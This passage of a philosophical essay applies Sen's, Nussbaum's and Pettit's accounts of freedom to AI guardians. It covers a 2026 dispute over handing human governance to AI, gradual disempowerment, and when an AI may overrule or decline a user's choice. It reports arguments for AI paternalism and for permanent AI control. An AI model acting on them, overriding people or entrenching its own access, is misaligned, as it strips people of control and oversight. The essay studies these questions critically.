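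Robeyns's procedure is meant to reduce bias, but it cannot guarantee that the right people take part. Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* object that she and Nussbaum work in much the same way, by proposing a list to highly educated readers, getting feedback and amending it. Anna is unlikely to be one of those readers.

### Three ways to write an AI's list

A philosopher's list of capabilities has no force until somebody adopts it, and Nussbaum insists on keeping proposal and adoption separate. She regards her list as a basis for persuasion, and thinks it would justify sanctions against a state only in very grave circumstances. But a list in an AI's specification starts to affect people as soon as the company releases the system, whether or not anyone has persuaded them to accept it.

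The simplest method is for developers to write a fixed list. Anyone can read it if the company publishes it, and Anna's contentment cannot lower its thresholds. But it may reflect the assumptions of a small group, or the interests of their employer. A company that profits from dependence has a reason to prefer wording that a dependent customer can satisfy. A fixed list also preserves any mistakes in it. After visiting development projects in India, Nussbaum gave more emphasis to dignity, bodily integrity and control over one's environment. A developer who had permanently adopted her earlier list would have given Anna weaker protection in the areas where she most needs it.

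Public deliberation would give the people affected a say, as Sen wants. It can fail because a majority may leave out something that only a minority lacks. People may also take a very long time to recognise a serious loss. Nussbaum notes that for many centuries they did not see a wife's right to refuse sex as a crucial right of bodily integrity. People who had lived with AI guardians since childhood might likewise see no need to list control as a capability. Holding the deliberation before people become dependent on AI would help. Even then, people need education, free speech and some political power to deliberate properly, so their access to those things cannot depend on the vote.

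The AI could instead infer a list from what people do and say. This would avoid the delays of a public process and let the AI keep the list up to date and fit it to each person. But people's behaviour is poor evidence of which capabilities are central. Nussbaum observes that some motorcyclists would pay a lot for the freedom to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. An AI that ranked freedoms by willingness to pay would wrongly put riding without a helmet above voting. Adaptive preferences like Anna's would mislead it too. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object more generally that people's preferences change and that observers cannot identify them with certainty.

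Sen's own test is what people "have reason to value", but telling the AI to infer this would not settle which capabilities count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three readings of the phrase. Anna may have reason to value something because she has reasoned that it is valuable, because she would value it after proper reflection or public debate, or because it is valuable whatever she thinks. The first reading could leave her situation unchanged. The second lets the AI speak for a hypothetical Anna who has reflected more, and nobody can ask her whether the AI is right. The third requires the AI to know what is objectively good. The AI could also drop a capability from its inferred list without telling anyone, since the list need not be written down for people to check.

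Combining the three approaches would probably be safer than relying on any one of them. Developers could fix a short core of the capabilities people need in order to challenge the rest, above all education, free speech, practical reason and political participation. The public could then decide on details and thresholds, and the AI would infer only what a particular person wants from her own life. London and Heidari's model is compatible with this division because it keeps the shared minimums separate from personal values. The public would still need the power to change the core, or it would become the kind of fixed and final list that Sen opposed.

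### Using the list to audit AI

Developers can also use the list to judge an AI system's effects rather than build it into the system. Ratti and Graves propose doing this with Nussbaum's ten capabilities. Their audits cover which conversion factors users need to benefit from a tool and how its design accounts for them.

They show why this matters with a widely used health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used healthcare spending as a measure of need. Spending is a reasonable measure only for people who have access to care, and the designers had in effect assumed that everyone did.

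The audit has four steps. First, the developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool. Software then searches this account for passages that discuss conversion factors or take them for granted. Ethicists or social scientists interpret the results, then discuss design changes with the developers.

Ratti and Graves illustrate the audit with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients from their health records. The auditors might find that the company assumes everyone has a freezer and a microwave. They might also find that it prefers tidy electronic records to scanned ones, which could exclude patients from poorer areas. The example covers only one of the ten capabilities, and Ratti and Graves do not report testing the audit on a real system.

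These questions are useful for finding people whom a tool leaves out, but less useful for finding people whom it makes dependent. Ruth's meal service from the previous section would do well on both questions because she has to do almost nothing to use it, even though after a year she can no longer cook. Ratti and Graves recognise that technology can reshape institutions and people's ideas of what a capability is. Their audit would address the pampered-pet problem better if it included a question about how the tool changes its users' conversion factors over time.

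### Can a machine apply the list?

Human auditors can argue about whether Anna controls her environment. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, distinguishes judging a system by outside commitments from building those commitments into its design. If developers build the capability list into a system, the system itself has to judge whether Anna controls her environment, perhaps many times a day.

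Heitzig and Potham object to London and Heidari's approach, arguing that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile and that a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to use one. They repeat the objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They would rather rely on structural knowledge, such as which actions are available and what is likely to follow from each. A machine could use that knowledge to work out that Anna cannot open her front door, but not to tell whether her shelter is "adequate", she takes part in politics "effectively" or a search of her home is "unwarranted". Nussbaum's entries use all three words.

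The objection is weaker than it first appears, because Heitzig and Potham's approach also requires some understanding of meaning. Their 2025 model uses social norms to predict how people will behave, and they say that systems based on language models already understand such norms. A machine that understands norms may also be able to recognise adequate shelter.

A more serious problem is that the AI would interpret the words that are supposed to restrain it. If it reads "effectively" loosely enough, Anna meets the standard without any change to her life. Developers could reduce this risk by having people or a separate system make the judgement. Heitzig and Potham instead propose an objective that needs no list, based on how many possible goals a person could achieve. That removes the dispute over wording, but they then have to explain why being able to vote should count for more than being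 able to whistle upside down.

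## Agency freedom and the problem of the kind master

Suppose Anna's AI works through Nussbaum's list and restores everything it has taken from her. It gives her the passwords to her accounts and the codes to her doors. It helps her find a job, teaches her to manage her money and drives her to the polling station. It never takes any of this back, but it keeps administrator access to all of it, so it could take everything back tomorrow and she could not stop it. Sen and the political philosopher Philip Pettit disagree about whether people who depend on someone else's goodwill in this way have all the freedom that matters.

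### Well-being and agency

In "Well-being, Agency and Freedom", lectures published in 1985, Sen considers a person both as someone whose life can go well or badly for her and as an agent with goals she tries to bring about. Her goals probably include her own well-being, but they may also include her daughter's career, the survival of a language or the end of a war. For both well-being and agency, Sen separates what she achieves from what she is free to achieve, which gives four things to assess.

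- **Well-being achievement** is how well her life actually goes for her.
- **Well-being freedom** is how well it could go, given the lives in her capability set.
- **Agency achievement** is how far the goals she values come about, whether or not she benefits.
- **Agency freedom** is her freedom to bring about whatever goals she values, including goals other than her own well-being.

Sen uses the case of someone who gains the power to prevent harm to another person to show that agency freedom and well-being can move in opposite directions. Suppose she is having lunch by a river when a stranger falls in, and only she is close enough to help. Her agency freedom has grown because she can now do something she cares about enormously. But her well-being falls whatever she does. If she jumps in, she will be cold and may get hurt, and if she stays on the bank, she will have to live with having watched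 someone drown.

A guardian that cared only about Anna's well-being would keep her away from rivers and would have a reason not to tell her that her brother needs a kidney. Switching from well-being achievement to well-being freedom would not solve this, because knowing about the kidney also lowers the highest well-being she can achieve. So a capability standard can permit a good deal of paternalism if it counts only capabilities that benefit the person who has them. London and Heidari's personal point of view, v, is more protective because people's considered values can include helping their brothers.

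In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen suggests that a state may have better grounds for helping a man overcome hunger than for helping him build a monument to his hero, even if the man cares more about the monument. An AI could likewise give priority to basic needs when it hands out help, while leaving people free to spend their own time and money on monuments.

### Getting your way and being in control

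Agency freedom has two parts, which Sen calls effective power and procedural control. A person has effective power when things turn out as she would choose, no matter who brings this about. She has control when she does the choosing herself. In one of Sen's examples, an accident leaves a man unconscious and a doctor can treat him in two ways. One treatment would be better for his health, but his companion knows that he would refuse it because of the animal experiments behind it. If the doctor uses the other treatment, the man has exercised no control, but the choice follows his values. Sen thinks this respects the man's freedom, and that a theory based only on control would leave this out. Similarly, he points out that few people control the measures that prevent malaria epidemics, but those measures let them live as they would choose.

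A capable AI could provide effective power on a very large scale. If Anna wants a war to end, she will probably be delighted whoever ends it. But if she wants to write a novel or bring up her children, an AI that does it for her doesn't fulfil her goal, because she wants to do it herself. Sen distinguishes between a person's goals being achieved and her helping to achieve them. The more of Anna's goals depend on her own involvement, the less a guardian can do for her by taking over.

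In later work, Sen also distinguishes between two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect concerns what a person can achieve, and the process aspect concerns how things come about, including whether anyone forces her. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines that Kim decides to stay at home one Sunday. In one version, thugs drag Kim out and dump him in a gutter, which damages both aspects of his freedom. In another, they order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves. Kim spends the day where he meant to, but the thugs have still interfered with his freedom.

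An AI that predicted Anna's choices perfectly and locked every door she was not going to use would treat her as these thugs treat Kim. Anyone who measured her capability set would notice the locked doors, but would find it harder to notice an AI that leaves the doors open and makes decisions before she does. It might accept a job on her behalf, correctly expecting her to approve, and let her resign if she objects. Her options are much the same as before, but she has stopped making the decisions. Sen says that capability is a good guide to opportunity but cannot deal adequately with process, so by his own account a capability standard needs a further rule about who decides and how.

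### Pettit's argument

Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which takes the slave as its model of an unfree person. A slave with a kind master might be able to do as he likes all his life, but republicans still call him unfree because he does so only with his master's permission. In the terms introduced earlier, the master dominates him without interfering.

In "Capability and Freedom: A Defence of Sen" (2001), Pettit connects this idea to capabilities. He says someone has a capability when her preference is decisive, so that she gets the thing if she prefers it. He then describes two ways a preference can seem decisive when it isn't. First, it may win only because she happens to want the right thing. A woman whose husband lets her go out only when she wants to visit his mother does not decide where she goes. Second, her preference may win whatever she wants,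 but only while somebody else looks on her kindly. Pettit argues that real capability must depend neither on what she happens to prefer nor on anyone's favour. He presents this as a requirement of Sen's approach if we take its concern with freedom seriously.

Anna's restored life passes the first test almost completely. If she wants to work or move house, she does, but she cannot end the AI's access if she wants to. Everything she has fails the second test, though, because it depends on the AI's continued willingness. London and Heidari's two conditions would not reveal this because the AI has added options to her capability set and removed none.

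Pettit's later book *On the People's Terms* (2012) gives two arguments that power matters even when nobody uses it. The first is that freedom requires all of a person's options to be open, not only the one she prefers, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by coming to prefer his cell, which is absurd. The second is that open options are not enough, since the prisoner could then free himself by flattering whoever has the power to close them, which Pettit thinks is equally absurd. The first argument is close to Sen's complaint about adaptive preferences, and the second extends that complaint from what people want to how they behave towards those in charge.

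The argument about flattery is weaker against some AI systems than against human masters. An AI with firm principles might ignore charm altogether, so Anna would have no reason to be careful around it. But her status would be the same, because she would still live in her own home on terms that another party set and could change.

Other philosophers reject the idea that unused power makes anyone less free. Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), imagines a gentle giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could easily rule them but hates the thought and goes off to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks it would be odd to say that the giant takes away his neighbours' freedom. For Kramer, freedom depends on how likely interference is, so Anna has lost very little if her AI is almost certain to stay benevolent.

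The giant has moved to a cave, but Anna's AI has the keys to her house. Kramer's approach also requires estimating how likely the AI is to change. This is hard because the estimate has to cover more than the AI's own goodwill. Its maker could alter it, a government could order changes, or somebody could break into it. Someone who fully accepts Kramer's argument may therefore still want Anna to have a second set of keys.

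Thomas Simpson raises a different objection in "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017). In any society, enough people acting together could overpower anyone they chose, so if the mere ability to interfere destroyed freedom, nobody would ever have been free. Pettit has to answer that power dominates people only when they do not control it. A government that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but in his view it need not dominate them if they share control of it on equal terms. People must therefore be able to dismiss an AI guardian, replace it or change its instructions, and it must be unable to stop them. It would be enough for the AI to give up its access, but not to promise never to use it.

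### Sen's reply

Sen accepts that domination matters, but he rejects freedom from domination as a substitute for capability. In *The Idea of Justice*, he explains why by imagining a disabled woman in three situations. She cannot leave her house without help. In the first, nobody helps her, so she stays in. In the second, a local social security scheme or volunteers acting out of goodwill always help her, so she can go out whenever she likes. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her.

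By the capability measure, the second and third women are equally able to go out, and the first is much worse off. By the republican measure, the second woman, who relies on goodwill, lacks freedom, as does the first, who has no help. Sen thinks each measure misses something. The republican measure alone would imply that the volunteers had done nothing for the second woman's freedom, though she can now get to the shops. He therefore keeps both measures and treats freedom as having several parts that cannot be reduced to one.

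Sen's position seems more useful for judging AI. Under Pettit's reading, an AI that cured Anna's blindness and an AI that ignored it might score the same, as long as each could do what it liked with her. A developer needs to be able to tell these two AIs apart. But a capability standard based on Sen's view would not by itself rule out a kind master, so it also needs a check on whether people could keep their options if the AI turned against them.

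This check is stricter than the earlier test of what Ruth could do if her helper stopped. Ruth's coach passes the earlier test because she has learned to cook for herself. It would still pass that test if it also controlled her bank account and front door, but it would fail this check because it could lock her out. An evaluator has to consider what happens if a helper resists, as well as what happens if it stops helping.

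### The handover dispute

In autumn 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued about putting everybody in Anna's position. The essayist Scott Alexander had published "Against Against Handover" in October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander separates two views that critics conflate. Successionists want AI to succeed humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists want humans to keep putting their own interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the second view plausible. He compares government to a service, which people might reasonably automate as they automate others. He describes five versions of handover, with names such as "President Claude" and "Night Watchman", and seems to favour the one he calls "God". If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned,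 he would ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objected that people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed. She could not see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. She also doubted that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Teslo, a scientist and writer, had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found the idea alarmingly common. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40 percent of AI safety people outside the labs share some form of it, though this is an impression from conversations, not a survey result.

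Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, noted that Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, though he has also backed technology to enhance the human brain so people can keep an advantage.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, attacked Alexander's premise that an AI could be "fully aligned" with humanity, arguing that humanity has nothing definite for it to align with. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control, and concludes that no single force could deserve authority over all of them. Existing governments also create losers when they settle conflicts. Zhou's stronger objection is that people who lose an election can try again, whereas "a permanent peace means permanent losers", and he thinks they would be right to reject it. Zhou,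 whose daughter was about to be born, wanted it on record that he did not consent.

Sen's and Pettit's distinctions help explain why the two sides talk past each other. The table compares a permanent handover with a delegation that people could end in practice, assuming in both cases that the AI is competent and means well.

| What we care about | Delegation people can end | Permanent handover |
|---|---|---|
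| Well-being achievement | In favour | In favour |
| Well-being freedom | In favour | In favour for health, travel and leisure; against for political control |
| Agency freedom: effective power | In favour | In favour only for goals the AI continues to serve |
| Agency freedom: control | Acceptable, if people keep the ability to govern | Against |
| Process aspect | Depends on how people agreed to it | Against, at least for those who never agreed |
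| Freedom from domination | Acceptable | Against |

Alexander's case is strongest on well-being and effective power. Mills describes its supporters as arguing that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. Williamson's humanoids reached the same conclusion. If an AI government would prevent a great deal of illness and war, anyone who opposes it has to admit that keeping humans in control would allow deaths it would have prevented.

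The comparison with a service is also partly right, since most people do not mind who runs the waterworks as long as the water is clean. But if the water is dirty, they can complain to a government, and vote that government out if it does nothing. If an AI governed permanently, they would have no higher authority to turn to.

A defender of handover could reply that a single voter has almost no control over a government today, so she would lose almost nothing. That is true of her personal influence over outcomes. The republican answer is that she and her fellow citizens control the government together, and none of them needs another's permission. An AI that listened to each citizen more attentively than any politician does could increase everyone's influence and still leave them all dependent on its willingness to listen.

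Agency freedom covers whatever goals a person values, so Sen's definition does not rule out people exercising their agency by freely choosing a handover that gives it up. John Stuart Mill rejected the individual version of this choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery in the name of freedom, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose. Even someone who disagrees with Mill can object that a permanent handover would also bind people who voted against it and people not yet born. Teslo's worry about consent applies to both groups.

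### Losing control without handing it over

The AI companies' leaders mostly said they opposed handover. Mills quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI opposing it, but she also reports, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded the same day, 25 November. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society must not give up legitimacy or self-determination to gain efficiency or security. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* adds that he thought the case against autocracy applied equally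 to government by AI. In Sen's terms, this is an argument from process, so it would hold even if the AI governed better.

Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other company leaders. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

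The earlier remarks are mixed. Mills quotes Amodei as wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but also as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Neither remark conflicts with the denial. A passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to reconcile with it. He described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps on principles derived from human values. People in such an economy would depend on the systems' favour for their income, and would have strong reason to learn what the systems reward.

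Amodei defends his position by distinguishing between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. The distinction is sound for any single task, but Anna's AI also began with tasks. It paid a bill and booked a doctor's appointment, and neither decision amounted to governing her. Amodei partly recognises this problem, since he would slow or stop automation where it threatened severe job disruption, or where AI was helping to build its successors without adequate human supervision. The second case is near. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, already wrote more than 90 percent of the company's codebase in September.

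*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, explains how many separate acts of automation could add up to a loss of human control, even if nobody decides to hand over power and no AI seizes it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they could not work without people. Companies needed workers and customers. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who could strike, desert or refuse to cooperate. Once AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it. People may keep their votes and legal rights, but they lose the bargaining power that helped make institutions respect them. The losses also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on changing laws, and states that no longer need taxpayers have less reason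 to resist.

People can probably keep some influence over institutions that no longer need them. Retired people and people with severe disabilities have rights and political influence in many countries although employers do not need them. But they share those rights with a large majority who work and pay taxes, and it is uncertain what would happen if full automation meant that nobody was needed. States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect guide. Political scientists have long argued that such states are less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, is an exception, though its government still taxes and employs many Norwegians. Its example at least suggests that strong institutions are more likely to last if people build them before the money arrives.

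The argument also raises the problem of domination again. Once the state no longer needs a citizen's cooperation, she can't insist on her rights and has to hope that the powerful go on respecting them. Her capability set might even grow, as Anna's did. So checking each AI system for its effect on its own users would not be enough, because every system could pass while people as a whole lost the power to change course.

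Mowshowitz doubts that any arrangement would keep people in control for long once superintelligent AI exists. He does not object to delegation as such, and points out that he hands decisions to an AI whenever he uses one to write code. But apart from not building superintelligent AI, every alternative to handover he knows of seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure.

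Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, is more hopeful. In Mowshowitz's account, Barak wants people to use monitoring and control to stay in charge of AI, and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. This would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz's claim that there is no stable alternative is a judgement about the plans people have proposed so far, and a workable cap would be a reason to revise it. Without a cap, a company that built a capability standard into its AI could protect its customers' control over their own lives and still lose the market to a competitor without such a standard.

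## When protecting capabilities means overruling a choice

A company that tried to protect its customers' control over their lives would soon meet customers who wanted to give up that control. Suppose Anna, who is forty, healthy and well informed, finds decisions tiring. She asks the company's AI to make all of them for her, from her investments to her friendships, so that she can spend her time in the garden. The AI warns her that people who stop managing their own affairs forget how to, and that in five years she will probably be unable to start again. She thinks about it for a month and still wants to go ahead.

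Suppose a competent adult asks an AI to help her carry out a considered decision that will shrink her capability set. Refusing for her own good would be paternalism. A capability standard gives reasons both to help and to refuse, because the freedom to choose a way of life now and the ability to choose a different one later both have value under it.

### The charge of paternalism

Deneulin (2002), in *Perfectionism, Liberalism and Paternalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argues that policies based on the capability approach cannot avoid promoting one conception of the human good. Philosophers call such policies perfectionist. Perfectionism doesn't have to involve paternalism, since a government that believes opera is good for people can just subsidise the tickets. But somebody confident about what is good for others will be tempted to overrule their choices, and Deneulin asks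 how far the fear of this is justified.

According to Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, capability theorists emphasise capabilities, which people may leave unused, to avoid paternalism, but they fall back on the functionings that make opportunities worth having to avoid making a fetish of opportunities. He thinks they can avoid paternalism entirely only if they value freedom regardless of its content. As far as possible, he would give a person who has trouble walking money to pursue whichever capability she likes, rather than specifically an operation on her legs.

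An AI that followed Carter would not have to judge whether managing money matters more than gardening. But it would lose its reason for treating control over one's life as more important than a choice between washing liquids. Following Carter would not settle Anna's case either, because someone who values her freedom regardless of what it lets her do must still decide whether she may use it all up at forty.

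Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, objects that Nussbaum's list implies that some people's lives lack something essential. On that list, for instance, a dignified life requires an opportunity for sexual satisfaction, even for an asexual person. Begon would instead define each capability as control over an area of life. An asexual person can value control over her sexual life, and a deaf person can value control over her sensory experience, which might mean having an interpreter and visible traffic signals rather than an implant.

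This revision works well for AI. Anna can delegate her finances to an AI and still control them, as she could with an accountant, and nobody has to claim that she would be better off doing her own accounts. But she no longer controls them if she can never take them back. Begon's version would therefore give grounds to object only to irrevocable delegation, though it does not by itself settle whether people may give up control permanently.

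Leaving the choice to Anna has a drawback too. The course notes from Pomona College point out that people who are free to decide whether to use their capabilities will decide based on whatever preferences they have, including malformed ones. If the AI had spent years encouraging Anna to find decisions tiring, deferring to her would amount to deferring to the AI.

### Nussbaum's rule for adults

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments owe adults capabilities but should not make them exercise those capabilities. She sees a "huge moral difference" between promoting people's health and promoting their capability to be healthy, because only the second respects the way they choose to live. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), she claimed only that this approach avoids paternalism "to some extent", since her list of capabilities relies on an ideal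 of critical reasoning that plays little part in many people's lives.

Nussbaum thinks governments may overrule people's choices in some cases. They may make children go to school because adult capabilities depend on it. They must also treat citizens with respect, whether or not the citizens ask for it. She imagines a government that gives everyone a penny, lets them pay it back in exchange for respectful treatment and humiliates those who keep it. She thinks no government should offer that choice. She also expects nearly everyone who uses the capabilities approach to support a ban on slavery, even slavery by voluntary contract. She thinks reasonable people can disagree about hard drugs, dangerous sports and selling organs.

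Nussbaum's view of health seems to have changed. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), which Begon quotes, she thought it reasonable for a government to take a stand on health that to some extent "bypasses choice". By 2011 she rejected the philosopher Richard Arneson's proposal that governments should use their power to make people live healthily.

The exception that fits Anna is also in the earlier book. Nussbaum thinks interference will frequently be justified when adults want to "sign away a major capability in a permanent way", even if they are apparently not coerced. Anna wants to sign away practical reason and control over her environment, and she knows the loss will probably be permanent.

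Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, sorts Nussbaum's exceptions into five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. This amounts to a limited defence of paternalism, since anyone who accepts the capability approach must also accept some paternalism. But Claassen warns that some of the categories tend to expand, to the point where promoting functionings could become the rule rather than the exception. Whether that happens depends on how long the list of capabilities is, how high the thresholds are, and how far the theory holds people responsible for losing capabilities through their own choices.

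AI makes this expansion more likely, because many capabilities last only as long as people use them. Nussbaum notes that people usually acquire their internal capabilities through functioning, and can lose them if they have no opportunity to function. Anna would lose hers through disuse even though she had the opportunity to use them. To keep her able to manage money, somebody would have to make her do it, and the same goes for cooking, finding her way around and arguing with people. An AI that enforced practice in everything on the list would be using a theory about people's opportunities to dictate how they spend their time.

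The exceptions can stay few, because the case for requiring practice is much stronger for the abilities a person would need to reverse a choice than for the rest. If Anna forgets how to cook, she can learn again at sixty, provided she can still want to, judge the advice she gets and dismiss a helper that stands in her way. If she loses those abilities, she may never recover the others.

### Declining the irrevocable part

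Anna's handover could become irrevocable if her AI later refused to return control because she had once told it to refuse. The AI could accept every task she gives it but reject that one instruction, so that she can still take back control if she changes her mind. Similarly, courts in many countries will not enforce a contract of slavery, but they do not stop anyone from spending all day doing what somebody else says.

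People sometimes have good reason to restrict their own future choices. London and Heidari describe software that someone installs before a night out to stop himself from sending messages while drunk, and an AI that an older person sets up to disconnect scam callers or block gift card purchases after a suspicious message. They think these limits are acceptable because the person starts them, and because the limits are narrow, short and aimed at behaviour the person can foresee. Anna started her handover herself, but it covers everything and has no end date.

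The handover could also become irrevocable because Anna's abilities fade, and a right to leave would then be of little use to her. The AI could ask, as a condition, that she run her own household for one month a year, or review the arrangement every spring with a friend who has no connection to the company. London and Heidari do not discuss a case where she refuses, but over a long enough period the takeover would probably leave her unable to live any life that meets the basic minimums. That would violate Condition 1 of their model, which has no exception for consent.

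Refusing Anna does not break the condition. In their model, never offering a service does not count as an interaction, although withdrawing one she already depends on does. A company can therefore avoid much of the conflict by never offering irrevocable guardianship, and it then doesn't have to judge customers one at a time. Doing this for the customers' own good is still mildly paternalistic, but it leaves Anna free to neglect her affairs or find a human to run them.

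### Four conditions for overruling someone

Most conflicts between a helper and a person will be smaller than Anna's handover. London and Heidari take their example of justified paternalism from Goldman (1980). Two friends are talking on a subway platform. One means to take the A train uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a downtown train. The other follows him in, grabs his hand and drags him off. He is annoyed until she tells him it was the wrong train.

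In their view, overruling a competent adult is justified only if all of the following hold:

1. The helper knows what the person would choose if he could make an informed, considered choice by his own values.
2. The person is ignorant of some fact that would lead him to choose differently.
3. The helper cannot, in the circumstances, tell him the fact and let him choose for himself.
4. The means are proportionate, so that the burden on the person does not outweigh the risk of his missing the better outcome.

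Pulling the friend off the train satisfies all four conditions. Stopping the whole train, or injuring him to keep him on the platform, would have been disproportionate. Anna's handover does not satisfy the conditions, because the AI has already told her the relevant facts, so the AI could not use this argument to justify overruling her.

It is unclear whether a highly capable AI would meet the conditions more often than a friend would. It would probably know people's values better, but if real mistakes are rare, even a good judge can be wrong most of the times it intervenes. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of Anna's decisions look odd to the AI, and 20 of them are mistakes by her own values. An AI that catches 95 percent of the mistakes but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980 decisions will overrule her 68 times and be wrong 49 times. If it wrongly flags only one decision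 in a thousand, it will overrule her about 20 times and be wrong about once. So better AI could largely remove the worry about misjudged values, except where the AI has shaped the values it predicts.

A capable AI would also find people ignorant of something nearly all the time. A friend on a platform seldom knows a decisive fact that the other person doesn't, but an AI that had read every medical journal would know one about most of Anna's meals. As the gap in knowledge grows, the second condition stops restraining the helper.

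Most of the protection then depends on the third condition, and how strict that condition is depends on what "cannot tell him" means. If it means that there is no time, a capable AI will rarely meet the condition, because it can explain almost anything quickly, patiently and in words that suit the listener. Emergencies would still qualify, and London and Heidari give the example of a car that brakes by itself when the driver is distracted. If the phrase also covers facts that a person couldn't understand without years of study, a superintelligent AI could meet the condition constantly. The narrow reading protects people much better. An adult who cannot follow the details can still be told that an expert expects the plan to fail, and can decide whether to trust the expert, as patients do with surgeons.

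An AI can easily keep each intervention proportionate by acting gently, for example by reordering a menu or delaying a message by an hour. But a thousand such adjustments may each impose almost no burden and together leave Anna with very few decisions of her own, so their combined effect must be proportionate too.

A very persuasive AI might never need to overrule anyone. It could talk Anna out of a decision and truthfully report that she had made up her own mind. London and Heidari treat controlling someone's information to steer their choice as deception. This covers an AI that leaves out inconvenient facts, but it does not clearly cover one that tells Anna only true and relevant things in an order and tone chosen to persuade her.

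### Adults, children and pets

So far Anna has had the standing of an adult. Someone might reply that next to a superintelligent helper, every adult is more like a child or a pet, and that different rules apply to children and pets. Nussbaum discusses such rules in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Silvers and Stein explain in *Disability and the Social Contract* that Nussbaum's book proposes to extend justice to three groups that social contract theory traditionally leaves out: people with disabilities, poorer nations and animals.

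Nussbaum defends a respectful paternalism towards animals, attentive to how each species flourishes. Because people have bred domestic animals to depend on them, she would treat these animals as companions with entitlements of their own, under the care of prudent human guardians, rather than simply set them free.

Even this rule requires more than comfort. A dog that is warm and well fed but never runs or meets another dog is not flourishing as a dog. Planning one's own life is part of how humans flourish, so an AI that applied the rule to humans would have to leave them some planning and could not do everything that Williamson's humanoids do. But the owner still decides how long the walk is, and the dog has nobody to complain to. The rule also shows how dependence can come to justify guardianship, because once breeding has made dogs unable to manage alone, guardianship is the kindest option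 left.

Whether Anna counts as an adult depends on whether competence is a fixed standard or a comparison with whoever is offering to take over. Lawyers treat it as a fixed standard. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. An unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity, and she does not become a ward because her doctor, the judge or anyone offering help is more intelligent than she is.

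A wider gap in ability than the one between parent and toddler would not by itself justify more authority, though one could object that people set the standard in a world where adults have roughly similar abilities. The gap is only part of what justifies a parent's authority. A toddler cannot yet protect her own future, and good parents use their authority to make her able to do without them, which is also Nussbaum's reason for compulsory schooling. Over time, an AI guardian would make adults less able to do without it.

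A greater threat to Anna's standing is that the legal test depends on the decision in question. If AI systems ran an economy so complicated that no human could understand the information relevant to governing it, everyone would fail the test at once. English law provides a partial safeguard, since others may treat a person as unable to decide only after taking all practicable steps to help her. This duty would be demanding for an AI, because the better it is at explaining things, the more steps are practicable.

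### From guardians to supporters

Guardianship for people with cognitive disabilities has been moving away from the traditional standard, under which a guardian decides according to the person's best interests. Under the later standard of substituted judgment, the guardian tries to decide as the person would have, given her own values. London and Heidari cite the wide acceptance of substituted judgment as support for measuring help by a person's life plan.

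Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that states must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants even after a serious effort, those around her should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Australia and Canada, however, declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances.

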